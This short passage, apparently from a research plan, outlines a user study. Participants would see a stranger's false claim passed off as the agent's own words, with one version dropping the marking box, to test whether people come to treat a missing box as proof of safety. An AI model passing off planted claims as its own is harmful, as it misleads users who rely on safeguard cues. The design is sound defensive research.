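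In the final week, the researchers could add one more fault to test what happens when the safeguards fail. Everyone would get a stranger's false claim written as though it were the agent's own, and the third version would show the claim without a box. If people with that version caught the claim less often than people with the ordinary briefing, they would have learned to treat a missing box as a sign of safety.
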